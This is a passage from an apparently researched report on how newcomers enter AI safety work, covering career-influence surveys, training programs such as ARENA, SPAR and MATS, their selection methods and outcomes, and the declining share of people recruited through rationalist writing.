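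| Survey announced on LessWrong | Readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum | AI risk | Yes |
| AE Studio, 2024 | About 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists | Views and personality | No |
| MATS, 2025 | 123 alumni | Careers after the program | Only about MATS itself |
| Barnes, 2025 | 38 leaders of AI safety organizations | Hiring | No |

### Dividing the credit for a career

Even with a perfect sample, it would be hard to divide the credit for one person's career. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety club and made most of his close friends there. At one of the club's retreats he talked with Buck Shlegeris, who now heads Redwood. He then applied to MATS, worked at Redwood through the program, and stayed. Kaufman thinks he probably needed both that conversation and the chance to work there first to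 get the job. Someone sorting his answers could reasonably file them under a university group, a retreat, a person, MATS or Redwood.

Survey results also depend on how many answers people may give. Ryan Kidd ranked HPMOR fourth among seven influences on his career, so he would have counted towards Yudkowsky's share if Open Philanthropy had asked for his top four influences, but not if it had asked for his top three.

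Limits like this may hide the influence of texts in particular. Someone with a history like Nanda's could easily fill four places with later groups, camps and internships and leave out the novel that first led to them. People may also overstate a book's influence, because a book makes a neater start to a life story than a series of half-remembered conversations.

In the 2020 survey, 13 of the 217 respondents said they had discovered two sets of ideas separately, often the rationalist community and effective altruism, and only later learned that they were connected. More may have had the same experience, since Open Philanthropy did not ask about it. About 15% of respondents had more than one possible source for their first exposure, sometimes because they could not remember which came first.

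Bergal's 2026 post describes the careers of nine people at length. Only two of them, Nanda and Kidd, mention reading rationalist writing, and both also credit an EA group, so it would be misleading to assign either wholly to the rationalist route. Most of the others credit university groups, friends, workshops or fellowships. These nine cases can't show how common each route is, because Bergal looked for people who had started within the past five years and says she chose the examples partly to illustrate her argument.

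None of these methods measures how people's careers would have differed without the influences they named, although Open Philanthropy did ask its 2020 respondents whether another event could have had a similar effect on them. Someone who found AI safety through LessWrong in 2012 would probably name LessWrong regardless of whether they would otherwise have found the subject through *Superintelligence* two years later or become a trader instead.

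### A better study

A better survey would begin with a list of everyone working in AI safety on a particular date. Researchers could build the list from organizations' staff pages, the bylines of recent papers and fellowship alumni lists, then invite people from it at random. A university or survey company that gives no grants should ask the questions and keep the answers anonymous. About 330 replies would give roughly the same margin of error as in 2023, but the margin would be meaningful because people were invited at random.

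Survey questions should be about AI safety, not doing good in general. They should cover separately where respondents first met the idea of AI risk, what convinced them, where they learned to do the work, and how they got their first paid position. Respondents should answer in their own words before seeing a list of options. Researchers could check some answers against records from the time, such as old application forms or the date someone joined LessWrong. This would help with faulty memory, although join dates would miss people who read the forum for years without an account.

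The study should also follow people who did not stay. A group of new LessWrong users, first-year students or camp applicants could answer a few questions now and every two years after that. Their answers would show how many people read about AI risk and then did something else, which no survey has reported so far.

Measuring the counterfactual effect of an influence would require comparing similar people who did and did not encounter it. Mikhail Samin's 1,500 Russian olympiad winners would have been an unusually good group for this comparison. He could have emailed information about AI safety to a random half of them and compared the two halves several years later.

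Even that list is probably too short to detect an effect on careers. If 1% of winners would enter AI safety without an email and 2% with one, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An effect on an earlier step, such as taking an introductory AI safety course, would be easier to detect. If the email raised the share who took a course from 5% to 10%, about 430 people in each half would be enough. Samin's list was long enough for that test, but researchers would still need to find out how many people who take such a course later work in the field.

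## How do the machine-learning training programs recruit?

A newcomer to AI safety in 2026 often starts with a university group or an online course, then learns machine learning at a bootcamp. The next steps are a small project under an experienced researcher and then a full-time fellowship or a job at a laboratory, nonprofit or government institute. Each stage gives the organizers of the next one evidence for judging applicants, much as forum posts did for self-taught researchers.

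| Stage | Example | Format | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | University group or BlueDot Impact course | Usually part time | Whether someone stays interested and follows the arguments |
| Bootcamp | ARENA | Four or five weeks, full time | Programming, mathematics and speed of learning |
| Mentored project | SPAR | Three months, part time and remote | Whether someone has a skill that a researcher needs |
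| Fellowship | MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, full time | Whether someone can do research |

Many people skip stages or take them in a different order. Eight of the 26 people who finished ARENA's bootcamp in June 2026 had already worked or done research in AI safety. Some employers told Barnes that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough about AI to get a job outside technical research.

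### University groups and BlueDot

University groups, such as the Harvard club where Adam Kaufman started, run reading groups, talks and retreats. Anyone can attend, so selection depends mainly on who keeps coming. In the fall of 2025, the nonprofit Kairos gave money and mentoring to 65 student organizers at 51 universities through its Pathfinder Fellowship. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says such groups have a strong record but easily fall apart without good organizers.

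BlueDot Impact has run courses on AI safety since 2021. According to 80,000 Hours, its staff of seven has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full time in the field. 80,000 Hours estimates that if the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot would deserve credit for nearly 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, and if it is right, about 909 of the 1,000 would have joined anyway.

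BlueDot's figure of 1,000 is close to 80,000 Hours' estimate for the whole field, which puts the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI in 2025 at just "over a thousand". Either the field has grown very quickly since then, or BlueDot counts jobs that others would leave out. Adding the totals from BlueDot, ARENA and MATS could also count the same researcher more than once.

### Bootcamps and first research projects

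Redwood Research and Lightcone, the organization behind LessWrong, held the first Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley in January 2022. Programmers spent three weeks learning to build and train modern AI models. Buck Shlegeris had moved from MIRI to Redwood by then.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, offers similar training in London. Participants build a language model from scratch, study what happens inside it, train agents that learn by trial and error, and design tests of a model's behavior. They spend the last week on their own project. Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. ARENA looks for technical ability, especially in Python. It also looks for people likely to go into safety, because the same skills would be just as useful for making AI more capable.

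ARENA (2026) reports that 571 people applied for the program that ran from 25 May to 26 June. The program offered places to about 5 or 6% of them, which makes it roughly as hard to get into as MATS. Twelve of the 26 people who finished had a doctorate or were working towards one. Participants guessed that learning the material on their own would have taken almost ten weeks, and one thought they might never have learned it without the program's structure.

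Six participants finished the ARENA bootcamp with full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had secured them before it began. Another six were in hiring processes, two as a direct result of attending. ARENA therefore seems better at preparing people who are already close to the field than at finding new ones. It ran again from 5 October to 6 November, when it expected to take about 30 people and covered their travel, housing and food but paid no stipend (ARENA, 2026).

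SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, began as a joint project of student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford, with 18 projects in its first wave. Kairos now runs the program, which had 80 projects and 309 mentees in the fall of 2025 and offered more than 130 projects in the spring of 2026. Mentors can give as little as two hours a week, and SPAR typically wants them to have as much research experience as a late-stage PhD student or someone who has completed MATS. People only a few years into research can therefore supervise newcomers.

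SPAR doesn't require research experience, but some projects are hard to join. One drew 249 applications in the fall of 2025. SPAR's *Advice for applying* tells people to choose projects that match skills they already have, because mentors often want something specific, such as economics or a particular programming language, and will turn down brilliant applicants who lack it.

### How MATS grew

MATS began in late 2021 as a part-time project run by Stanford students. It first took open applications in the summer of 2022, when it accepted 33% of applicants. By the summer of 2025 it had 98 scholars and 57 mentors. Ryan Kidd says that summer's program accepted 4.3% of everyone who started an application, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. He has also cited a figure of about 15%, which presumably describes an earlier program.

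MATS planned for 120 fellows (formerly called scholars) and 100 mentors in the summer of 2026. It then held its first autumn program, from 28 September to 4 December, as part of a move to three programs a year. The next program begins on 19 January 2027 and will give fellows a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and free housing and food. Fellows who do well can apply for another 6 to 12 months of funding, and about 80% of recent applicants for an extension have received one.

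### How MATS chooses its fellows

Applicants for the January MATS program first wrote two long answers, took a 20-minute reasoning test and named two references. Those who wanted to do experimental research then completed up to two assessments, one of research judgment and one of coding ability. Finally, mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and MATS matched mentors with applicants using both sides' preferences. Mentors can add their own interviews and work tests.

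MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers the summer of 2026. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed the first screen and 804 reached the mentors. Mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of all applicants. A language model did much of the early screening and scoring. MATS does not let applicants use language models to write any part of the application unless a test allows it.

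MATS also checked how well its selection methods worked in three programs. Scores on a standard coding test helped predict who got in but not how highly mentors later rated them. This may be partly because most people with poor scores were rejected, leaving mentors few weak programmers to compare with strong ones. But all the application data together explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three programs. MATS (2026) concluded that selection from applications is "fundamentally noisy". Many of the people MATS rejects would presumably have done as well as some of those it accepts.

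Applicants' views on AI risk mattered too. MATS asked applicants to order a list of risks and compared their answers with a reference order. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the fifth whose answers were closest to the reference, but only 3.8% of those in the fifth furthest from it. The number of AI safety activities an applicant listed made almost no difference. Longtime LessWrong readers probably find the risk question easier than most applicants do, so rationalist reading may still help indirectly.

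An applicant for the summer of 2024 reported spending 31 hours on the process, interviewing with twelve mentors and receiving offers from five. The mentors were most interested in two projects: a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from AI models, and tests of how well AI systems can act on their own. They asked much less about the applicant's software engineering or a survey paper on AI deception. The applicant concluded that machine-learning research close to a mentor's interests mattered far more than other experience. The applicant was unusually successful, and some mentors choose differently. Neel Nanda, for example, relies mainly on a work task. But the applicant's interviews often turned into discussions of research ideas, and people who write on forums get plenty of practice at those.

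### Two invented applicants

Suppose Ana has spent two years posting on LessWrong about how an agent can trust its successors, and established researchers have praised her posts. She has never trained a model. Tom has published two experiments on detecting deception in language models but has never posted on a forum.

In the summer of 2026, MATS gave applicants for experimental research a combined score:

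score = 0.50 × research skill × relevance + 0.35 × technical skill + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up 50% of the technical skill score, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. The relevance score was 1 for research directly related to the mentor's area, 0.85 for related research and 0.6 for distant research. The marks out of ten below are invented.

| | Ana | Tom |
|---|---|---|
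| Research skill | 7 | 7 |
| Relevance | 0.6 | 1 |
| Machine-learning engineering | 1 | 9 |
| Software engineering | 4 | 8 |
| Mathematics | 9 | 5 |
| Soft skills | 8 | 6 |
| **Combined score** | **4.5** | **7.2** |

Ana is as good a researcher as Tom, but she loses 1.4 points because her research is on a distant subject. Even without that penalty, she would score only 5.9.

Mentors might rate her more favorably. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* calculated which weights would best have predicted the mentors' rankings. Mathematics rose from 7% to 23% of the total, and machine-learning engineering fell from about 17% to zero. With those weights, Tom's lead would shrink from 2.6 points to 1.2. Mentors ranked only 65 people, and the new weights predicted the rankings only slightly better than the old ones, so the result may not hold for other programs.

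Ana would do better to apply to Abram Demski, who now mentors at MATS. He describes the ideal applicant in terms of "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". If Ana has 8 for philosophy and 9 for mathematics, her product is 72, compared with 15 for Tom, who has 3 and 5. But only 36 of the 687 people who chose theory as one of their subjects in the summer of 2026 received an offer from MATS, and some of those 36 had also applied to do experiments.

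Ana would have been the obvious choice for a MIRI workshop in 2013 because of her mathematics and her record of posts like Kosoy's. Tom would have had little to contribute to a week on Löb's theorem. A few years later, he might have got into AIRCS or one of MIRI's workshops for machine-learning researchers, but those were a smaller part of what MIRI offered.

Ana could improve her chances at MATS by taking ARENA's course and running one small experiment on a question from her posts. Tom could improve his by writing up his experiments for LessWrong, which MATS recommends as a place to share ideas and get feedback.

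### Where MATS alumni go

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 (46%) replied. About half of the respondents were working or interning on alignment or on controlling AI systems that might not be trustworthy, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS has since reported that about 80% of all its alumni work in AI safety or security, and more recently that 75% of those from before 2026 do. About 10% of alumni have co-founded an organization or research team, such as Apollo Research or Timaeus.

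These are impressive results for any training program, but they partly reflect whom MATS selects. Someone who can already publish machine-learning research and wants to work on AI safety might find a job without MATS. People with good news may also have been more likely to answer the 2024 survey. Independent research can also provide an insecure income. One respondent had spent years applying for AI safety jobs and found working on short-term grants too stressful.

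Three alumni of the early programs told MATS that they went on to work on making AI more capable. Two of them were on Anthropic's team for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a large model, and one of those two also worked on alignment.

A MATS fellowship is valuable partly as a credential. In the program's 2025 alumni survey, 32 people said it had improved their skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, 24 cited professional connections, and 21 cited a reference from their mentor.

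### How AI companies recruit

AI companies can get to know future employees during their fellowships. In one large group within MATS, Anthropic runs a session at the start of the program where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood and elsewhere propose projects. Fellows have about a week to try some before choosing. Many later get long-term jobs at the same organizations.

Anthropic and OpenAI also run their own fellowships, in which people do safety research with help from company staff. Each company chooses its own fellows, but its tests can overlap with those of MATS. The applicant from 2024 had recently taken a coding assessment for Anthropic and submitted that score to MATS.

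### Rationalists in the newer programs

Many early readers of rationalist writing, including Kidd and Nanda, now teach or select newcomers. Kidd writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that he would probably have struggled to make the connections that helped MATS grow without a Lightcone workshop in winter 2021–22. Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. Mentors in summer 2025 also included Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger, both formerly at MIRI.

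Some of MATS's funding came from donors with ties to the rationalist community. MATS thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early donor to MIRI. It also thanked Open Philanthropy, which has closer ties to effective altruism than to the rationalist community.

Early MATS fellows often published on LessWrong, as rationalists did. In the 2024 survey, 45% had written a LessWrong post during or since MATS, more than had produced any other kind of publication. MATS now advertises its more than 215 research publications and their 17,000 citations. One respondent, who came to MATS after the rationalist route, wrote: "Besides reading the sequences, MATS was the most significant event of my life."

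### Do fellows still understand the risk?

Someone who hires for Lightcone told Kidd that the typical MATS participant had become steadily worse over the last few programs. They said half the fellows could not explain, by the end of the program, why AI might threaten human survival. In their view, ambitious people had learned to do well on whatever MATS measured, and companies' demand for machine-learning researchers had added to the problem.

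Kidd replied that the claim about half the fellows was wrong, and that technical ability had consistently risen by several measures, including mentors' ratings. He agreed that fellows now spent more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy, and thought this was good. MATS had tried workshops and reading groups on strategy many times, but few people took much interest.

Neither side's evidence is strong. The critic was generalizing from conversations. MATS's own analysis found that mentors' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four programs from 2024 to early 2026, which doesn't support a steady rise or fall. Different mentors may use different standards. An informal poll in the summer of 2025 found that a significant minority of fellows had preordered *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so there was still interest in Yudkowsky's argument.

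The length of the program may matter as much as who gets in. As with the Dovetail fellowship, three months suits a quick experiment better than a difficult idea. One mentor had started choosing people who would be happy to spend the whole program thinking, but a newcomer with no PhD or coding skills said such mentors were incredibly hard to find.

### Too many researchers

Kairos and Constellation, which runs a shared office and programs for AI safety workers, estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 fellows in other kinds of work. The estimate for research fellows is larger than 80,000 Hours' rough count of the whole field a year earlier. Even allowing for people who complete more than one fellowship or do one part time, there are unlikely to be enough research jobs for all the fellows.

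Meanwhile, other jobs are hard to fill. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship but heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire someone to help run the fellowship. Critics argue that the programs teach newcomers to see research as the only respectable way into the field. A person who would make an excellent manager or campaigner may give up on the field after failing to get a research fellowship.

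Kidd agrees with part of this. He thinks the field gives researchers too much status and founders too little, and that more organizations would give trained people more places to work. The Lightcone critic answered that anyone who only wanted the field to grow could join a large existing organization. The critic argued that founders need to understand the problem well, because a company can make money from work that has little to do with safety or even makes matters worse.

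An experienced recruiter gave a different defence of the research programs. For a senior management job, they would choose a former researcher over a business-school graduate. They had taught technical people to manage before, but did not think they could teach a manager enough about the technical work to set good priorities. This argument is fair for research managers but much weaker for jobs in fundraising, events or public communication, where a few months of research experience would help less.

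MATS now accepts applications for work in policy and governance, founding organizations, and building the AI safety field. ML4Good, a bootcamp, has added a non-technical version on governance. But most MATS offers still go to people interested in experimental research. In the summer of 2026, 107 of the 126 people with offers had applied for it as at least one of their choices.

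## How far has the rationalist share of newcomers fallen?

No long-running survey tracks how newcomers to AI safety found the field, so the best evidence of a trend comes from surveys of the neighbouring effective altruism movement, run every year or two since 2014. In the first EA Survey, 39.1% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, more than through any other source. By 2024 LessWrong's share was below 10%.

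### The EA Survey from 2014 to 2024

The EA Survey has two relevant questions. Respondents can give only one answer about where they first heard of effective altruism, but they can select everything that was important in getting them involved.

| Survey | First heard through LessWrong | First heard through Scott Alexander's blog | LessWrong important for getting involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 39.1% | Not an option | 44.1% |
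| 2018 | 12% | 5% | About 20% |
| 2019 | 9.6% | 6.8% | About 20% |
| 2020 | About 8% | About 5% | About 20% |
| 2024 | About 4% to 8% | 8.4% | About 20% |

The range for 2024 comes from the figures for women (3.6%) and men (7.7%). LessWrong's share of first exposures fell throughout the decade, but its importance for getting people involved roughly halved by 2017 and then held steady. Someone who finds effective altruism through a friend or 80,000 Hours may still start reading LessWrong a year later.

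In the original report on the first survey, *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues give a lower starting point. They found that 255 of 813 people, or 31.4%, had come from LessWrong. That total includes 92 people who answered "Other" and 68 who didn't answer. Without both groups, the share is 255 of 653, or 39.1%. Later analysts standardized the categories to compare years, and presumably used the smaller total. Leaving out people who skipped the question is reasonable, but those who answered "Other" had come from somewhere other than LessWrong. Including them gives 255 of 745, or 34.2%, which is probably the fairest figure. The fall is large whichever figure is used.

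### How much of the fall is real

A bigger problem is that the survey reached people through different channels over the years. In 2014, 288 of the 813 respondents arrived through a link on LessWrong. Hurford and colleagues had posted the survey there but not on the websites of 80,000 Hours, GiveWell or Giving What We Can, and they warned that they had probably oversampled LessWrong readers. In 2022, only 27 of about 3,500 respondents came through LessWrong, while 29% came through the EA Forum and 21% through 80,000 Hours. Some of the decline must therefore come from changes in who saw the survey.

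That can't explain all of it, though. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its own members around the time of the first EA Survey, LessWrong was their second most common introduction to the movement, after the Centre for Effective Altruism.

A better test is to compare people who joined in different years but answered the same survey, because the organizers recruited all of them through the same channels. Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford analyzed the 2017 survey and found that LessWrong was among the top three introductions for people who joined in each year from 2009 to 2015, but not among the top five for those who joined in 2016. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* also dates the start of the decline to around 2015.

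This comparison is also imperfect because people who came from different sources may have left the movement at different rates, as Moss, Schmiess and Reinstein point out in *EA Survey 2020*. If early LessWrong readers tended to stay while people who had seen a TED talk drifted away, the rationalist share of early newcomers would look larger than it was. That could exaggerate the decline, but it probably wouldn't produce such a sudden drop in 2016.

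The figures in the table cover everyone still in the movement, including people who joined ten years earlier, so they lag behind changes among newcomers. In 2024, LessWrong was more common among longer-standing members, so its share of that year's newcomers was probably below its overall share.

Leaf, an organization for altruistic students, provides a little evidence about teenagers. Its *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* covers 63 people aged 15 to 18 in the UK who had been offered places on its programs. LessWrong seemed less important to them than the EA Survey would suggest. Leaf itself was one of their most common introductions to EA, as expected given how the sample was chosen.

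### From effective altruism to AI safety

The EA Survey measures entry into effective altruism rather than into AI safety. Many respondents care mainly about global poverty or animals. The survey also leaves out machine-learning engineers who move to safety teams without ever calling themselves effective altruists, and LessWrong readers who study alignment but have no interest in the movement.

LessWrong's share seems to be higher among people who care about AI. In the 2018 survey, 26% of those who favoured work on AI and the long-term future had first heard of effective altruism through LessWrong, compared with 12% of all respondents. If that ratio still held in 2024, LessWrong's share among people who favour AI work would have been between 8% and 17%. Respondents to Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, who were closer to work on catastrophic risks than most effective altruists, were also somewhat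 more likely than that year's EA Survey respondents to have come from LessWrong or HPMOR.

But even the 26% doesn't show that LessWrong persuaded these people to care about AI. About 60% of the effective altruists who prioritise the long-term future used to favour another cause. Some of them may have found the movement through a LessWrong post about charities and changed their minds about AI years later, after talking to a friend. Others may have found the movement through GiveWell and then read the argument about AI on LessWrong, in which case the 26% doesn't include them.

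### Did readers move to Astral Codex Ten?

Some of the share that LessWrong lost went to Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, which became a more common introduction at about the same time. Rethink Priorities suggested that the blog was still bringing in people from a rationalist community that had scattered to other sites. The two sites' combined share was 17% in 2018, about 16% in 2019, about 13% in 2020 and between 12% and 16% in 2024. On this measure, most of the rationalist decline had happened by 2018.

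The blog, by then called Astral Codex Ten, even increased its share from 4.4% in 2022 to 8.4% in 2024. However, 14.6% of the 2024 respondents reached the survey through the blog, which does not appear among the main sources of respondents in 2022. Excluding them cuts the 2024 share to 4.6%, almost the same as in 2022. This overcorrects, because people who found effective altruism through the blog are also more likely to have found the survey there. Still, it suggests that most of the apparent rise came from how people heard about the survey.

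These readers also tended to be less engaged. In 2024, 11.9% of less engaged respondents had first heard of effective altruism through the blog, compared with 5.4% of more engaged respondents. The blog may therefore account for a smaller share of the people who change careers than of those who read about the movement and agree with it.

### Share and number

A source's share of newcomers can fall while the number of people it brings in rises. Suppose 100 people enter a field one year, 40 of them through LessWrong. Ten years later 800 people enter, 80 of them through LessWrong. LessWrong's share has fallen from 40% to 10%, but it brings in twice as many people.

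Both the number and the share of newcomers to effective altruism who came from LessWrong fell for a time. A little over 200 respondents to the 2018 survey had first heard of the movement in each year from 2009 to 2012, compared with about 700 in 2017. Rethink Priorities found that most sources were bringing in more people each year, but that the number from LessWrong had been falling since 2015. LessWrong's activity was low in those years, so the drop in recruits was real.

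AI safety has probably gone differently, because the field has grown so fast. It had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, based on counts of staff at known organizations. Roughly 600 of the 2025 workers were in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar jobs. These counts are rough because they miss many academics and Chinese research groups, and they include people at broader institutes who spend only part of their time on AI safety. They list 10 staff at CHAI, where a researcher thought the number should be about 18. But the 2025 total agrees with 80,000 Hours' estimate, and no comparable count is available for 2026.

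By a rough calculation, the rationalist share of newcomers could have fallen to about 6% without any drop in the number of people arriving by that route each year. The calculation assumes that 40% (about LessWrong's highest share in the EA Survey) of the 400 people in the field in 2022 had come by the rationalist route, and that they had all arrived since 2010. That would be 160 people in 12 years, or about 13 a year. The field then grew by 700 people in three years. At 13 a year, the rationalist route would have supplied about 40 of them.

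The true share was probably higher than 6%. In Open Philanthropy's 2023 survey, 11% of respondents named Yudkowsky's writing among their four main influences. If 11% of the 700 came by the rationalist route, that would be 77 people, about 26 a year, or twice the earlier rate. The number of people entering AI safety by this route has therefore probably held steady or grown, even though they are a much smaller share of the total. This estimate is rough because both percentages come from surveys of other groups and the calculation ignores people who left the field and were replaced.

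### Why the share fell

Neither the closure of rationalist programs nor the public interest in AI that followed ChatGPT can explain the decline before 2018. LessWrong's share in the EA Survey began to fall around 2015, when MIRI's summer fellowship was just starting. AIRCS continued until 2020, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

A better explanation for those years is that people were posting less on LessWrong and some of its best-known writers had moved to their own blogs. One reader of the EA Survey results suggested another possibility, that any site does best early on, when it reaches the people most likely to be interested, and then runs out of them. This probably applied to LessWrong, since by 2015 many of the mathematicians and programmers who would enjoy a long series of essays on reasoning had presumably come across it.

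Other routes were growing. In 2014 and 2015, 80,000 Hours introduced between 3% and 5% of EA Survey respondents to the movement. By 2024 it had introduced 15.8% of all respondents and 24.6% of the newest ones. The share introduced by local and university groups rose from 3% in 2015 to about 8%. Podcasts brought in 15.2% of newcomers in 2020, and more than half of those who gave details mentioned Sam Harris. Money also helped these routes, and LessWrong had no comparable funding. Another reader of the results pointed out that 80,000 Hours had spent $2.6 million on marketing in 2022, and that Open Philanthropy had put at least $211 million into expanding the part of the movement concerned with the long-term future.

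The rationalist share of newcomers would have fallen a long way even if MIRI had kept its programs going at the same size. At its busiest, AIRCS had room for about 90 to 135 people a year, and the summer fellowship for about 14. Those places were important for anyone who wanted to work on agent foundations, but they are few compared with the 2,000 or more research fellowships expected in 2026.

Public awareness probably matters most for people who have entered since 2023. 80,000 Hours notes that projects such as its own videos and *AI 2027*, a scenario of how advanced AI might arrive, are often someone's first introduction to AI safety. *AI 2027* can be hard to classify because Scott Alexander helped write it, and so can Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports survey answers from 89 people before and after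 a talk and discussion about the book at Harvard in March 2026. The questions were about the risk of extinction, not careers. But a student who was persuaded that evening would have met a central rationalist argument, perhaps without having heard of LessWrong. If surveys count people like that under "event" or "book", they will overstate the rationalist decline.

Job openings at AI companies don't usually introduce people to AI risk, but they offer a way into the field that doesn't depend on knowing the rationalist community. An engineer at Google can ask to join a safety team without impressing a grantmaker or moving to Berkeley. The 2025 count lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, together about 14% of the technical workers counted. Those figures are probably too low, but company jobs would have to be several times more common to account for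 much of the fall in the rationalist share. New training programs and wider publicity reach far more people than company hiring does.

### Influence at second hand

Surveys may now undercount rationalist influence on newcomers. EA Estonia's introductory course includes reading from LessWrong, and an organizer estimated that more than 80% of the group's members had found effective altruism or become involved through its courses. One of the EA Survey's analysts told the organizer that most people who join through a group's activities choose "EA group" in the survey. Those people would not count toward LessWrong's share of first exposures, even though some of their reading in the first weeks came from LessWrong.

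Personal contacts raise the same difficulty. They were the most common introduction in 2024, at 17.9%, but the survey had no question about how the friend or relative had become interested. If a LessWrong reader told three friends about AI risk, the reader would be counted under LessWrong and the friends under personal contact.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes newcomers whose mentors had entered the field by the older, rationalist route. Gabe, a Harvard student, received a copy of *The Precipice* when he started university and joined a group that met weekly to discuss existential risk. He then did a bootcamp on the inner workings of AI models and an internship, both at Redwood Research, and eventually joined OpenAI. Another interviewee, Max, went to the Bay Area for a three-day retreat and stayed six weeks because someone there offered him a job teaching at Redwood's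 machine-learning bootcamp. Neither account mentions rationalist writing, but Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, used to recruit for MIRI.

That is not enough to count Gabe and Max as rationalist recruits. A mentor who once worked at MIRI may teach only how to run experiments, and many MATS mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, where people have varied backgrounds. Kidd acknowledged that MATS fellows now spend less time reading about strategy, so newcomers can probably learn the work from people who read the Sequences without picking up much of the argument that brought those people into the field.

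## Whom did the rationalist routes select, and whom did they miss?

The people who entered AI safety through rationalist writing and programs had often enjoyed long essays or fan fiction, and they took an abstract argument about future machines seriously. MIRI's events also required mathematics or programming, and usually a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area. Few people had to pass all of these filters, but each one kept out some who could have done useful work. The filters also affect how much weight an outsider should give to the field's agreement that AI is dangerous.

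### Who reads the essays and the fan fiction

Most readers of rationalist writing are men. In LessWrong's community survey at the end of 2024, 81% of the 273 people who gave their gender were men and 12% were women. About 58% worked in or studied computing. HPMOR had brought 22% of respondents to the site, more than any other source, and it accounted for 8 of the 42 who had joined in the past year, almost a decade after Yudkowsky finished it.

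*The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares people who answered Scott Alexander's reader survey in early 2025 with the US public. Half of the readers had a graduate or professional degree, against 14% of the public, and 77% were not religious, against 27%. The analysis relied heavily on AI-written code, and its author warned that the results should be treated with suspicion. Some of Alexander's readers also live outside the United States. Even so, gaps this large are unlikely to be mistakes.

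The 2024 EA Survey shows who went from reading to getting involved, at least in effective altruism.

| Important for getting involved | Men | Women | White | Non-White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 23.7% | 11.3% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 28.8% | 13.1% | 26.4% | 17.2% |
| GiveWell | 38.1% | 26.4% | 37.4% | 26.3% |
| EA Forum | 19.2% | 16.3% | 16.1% | 25.4% |
| EA Virtual Programs | 6.3% | 10.7% | 5.8% | 12.0% |

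Men were about twice as likely as women to name LessWrong or Astral Codex Ten, while women were more likely to name personal contact with effective altruists (52.2% against 43.3%). The ethnic differences were smaller, and the analysts made so many comparisons that LessWrong's four-point gap could be partly due to chance. GiveWell, which is not a rationalist organization, had a slightly larger ethnic gap than Astral Codex Ten.

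About 69% of the survey's respondents were men and 26% were women. Combined with the table, those figures imply that about 80% of the people who credited LessWrong were men and 15% were women. LessWrong's own users have a similar mix, which suggests that the imbalance comes mainly from who reads the site rather than which readers get involved. The readers' occupations may explain much of it, since roughly 80% of software engineers are also men.

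The EA Survey covers effective altruists, so the differences among AI safety researchers could be larger or smaller.

### Negative reactions

Rationalist writing and organizations annoyed some of the people they helped. In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy asked respondents how they felt about each of 34 influences, from very negative to very positive. It encouraged them to include gut feelings, because people often hesitate to criticize without firm proof. It then calculated what share of the non-neutral answers were positive.

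Many influences received no negative answers. The ten that Open Philanthropy classed as rationalist or close to it scored lower on average, though some scored well. The lowest score, 17%, went to an influence outside that group.

Respondents were also more likely to say that a rationalist influence had made it harder for them to do good. Such answers were rare, though, making up less than 10% of the impact points for nearly all the influences. Yudkowsky's writing was still one of the strongest influences overall. Open Philanthropy did not publish a ranking of how people felt about each influence, so it is unclear how much respondents were reacting to his style, to CFAR's workshops or to something else.

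Rose pointed out that the survey would have missed people whom these influences had wholly repelled, although it might have included some who were partly repelled. For example, someone who hated a CFAR workshop but went on to work on biosecurity could say so in the survey, while someone who found the Sequences arrogant, stopped reading and forgot about AI risk would never have been invited to take it. The survey therefore probably understates the share of people who reacted badly to rationalist writing. But EA groups must have driven people away too, and the survey cannot show which community lost more potential recruits.

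### Who accepts abstract arguments

The Sequences use thought experiments to argue that machines nobody has built yet would be dangerous. Jacob Steinhardt, one of SPARC's founders, calls reasoning of this kind the philosophy approach to AI safety. The engineering approach starts from problems in existing systems that could get worse. Many machine-learning researchers are much more comfortable with the engineering approach.

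*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* describes a small test of this. About 28 researchers, picked at random from people with papers at major machine-learning conferences in 2021, rated eight introductory essays and talks. They gave the highest ratings to essays by Steinhardt, who is a machine-learning researcher, and the lowest to an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith, both of which are popular among effective altruists. Common complaints were that the materials were too philosophical or speculative and lacked empirical evidence.

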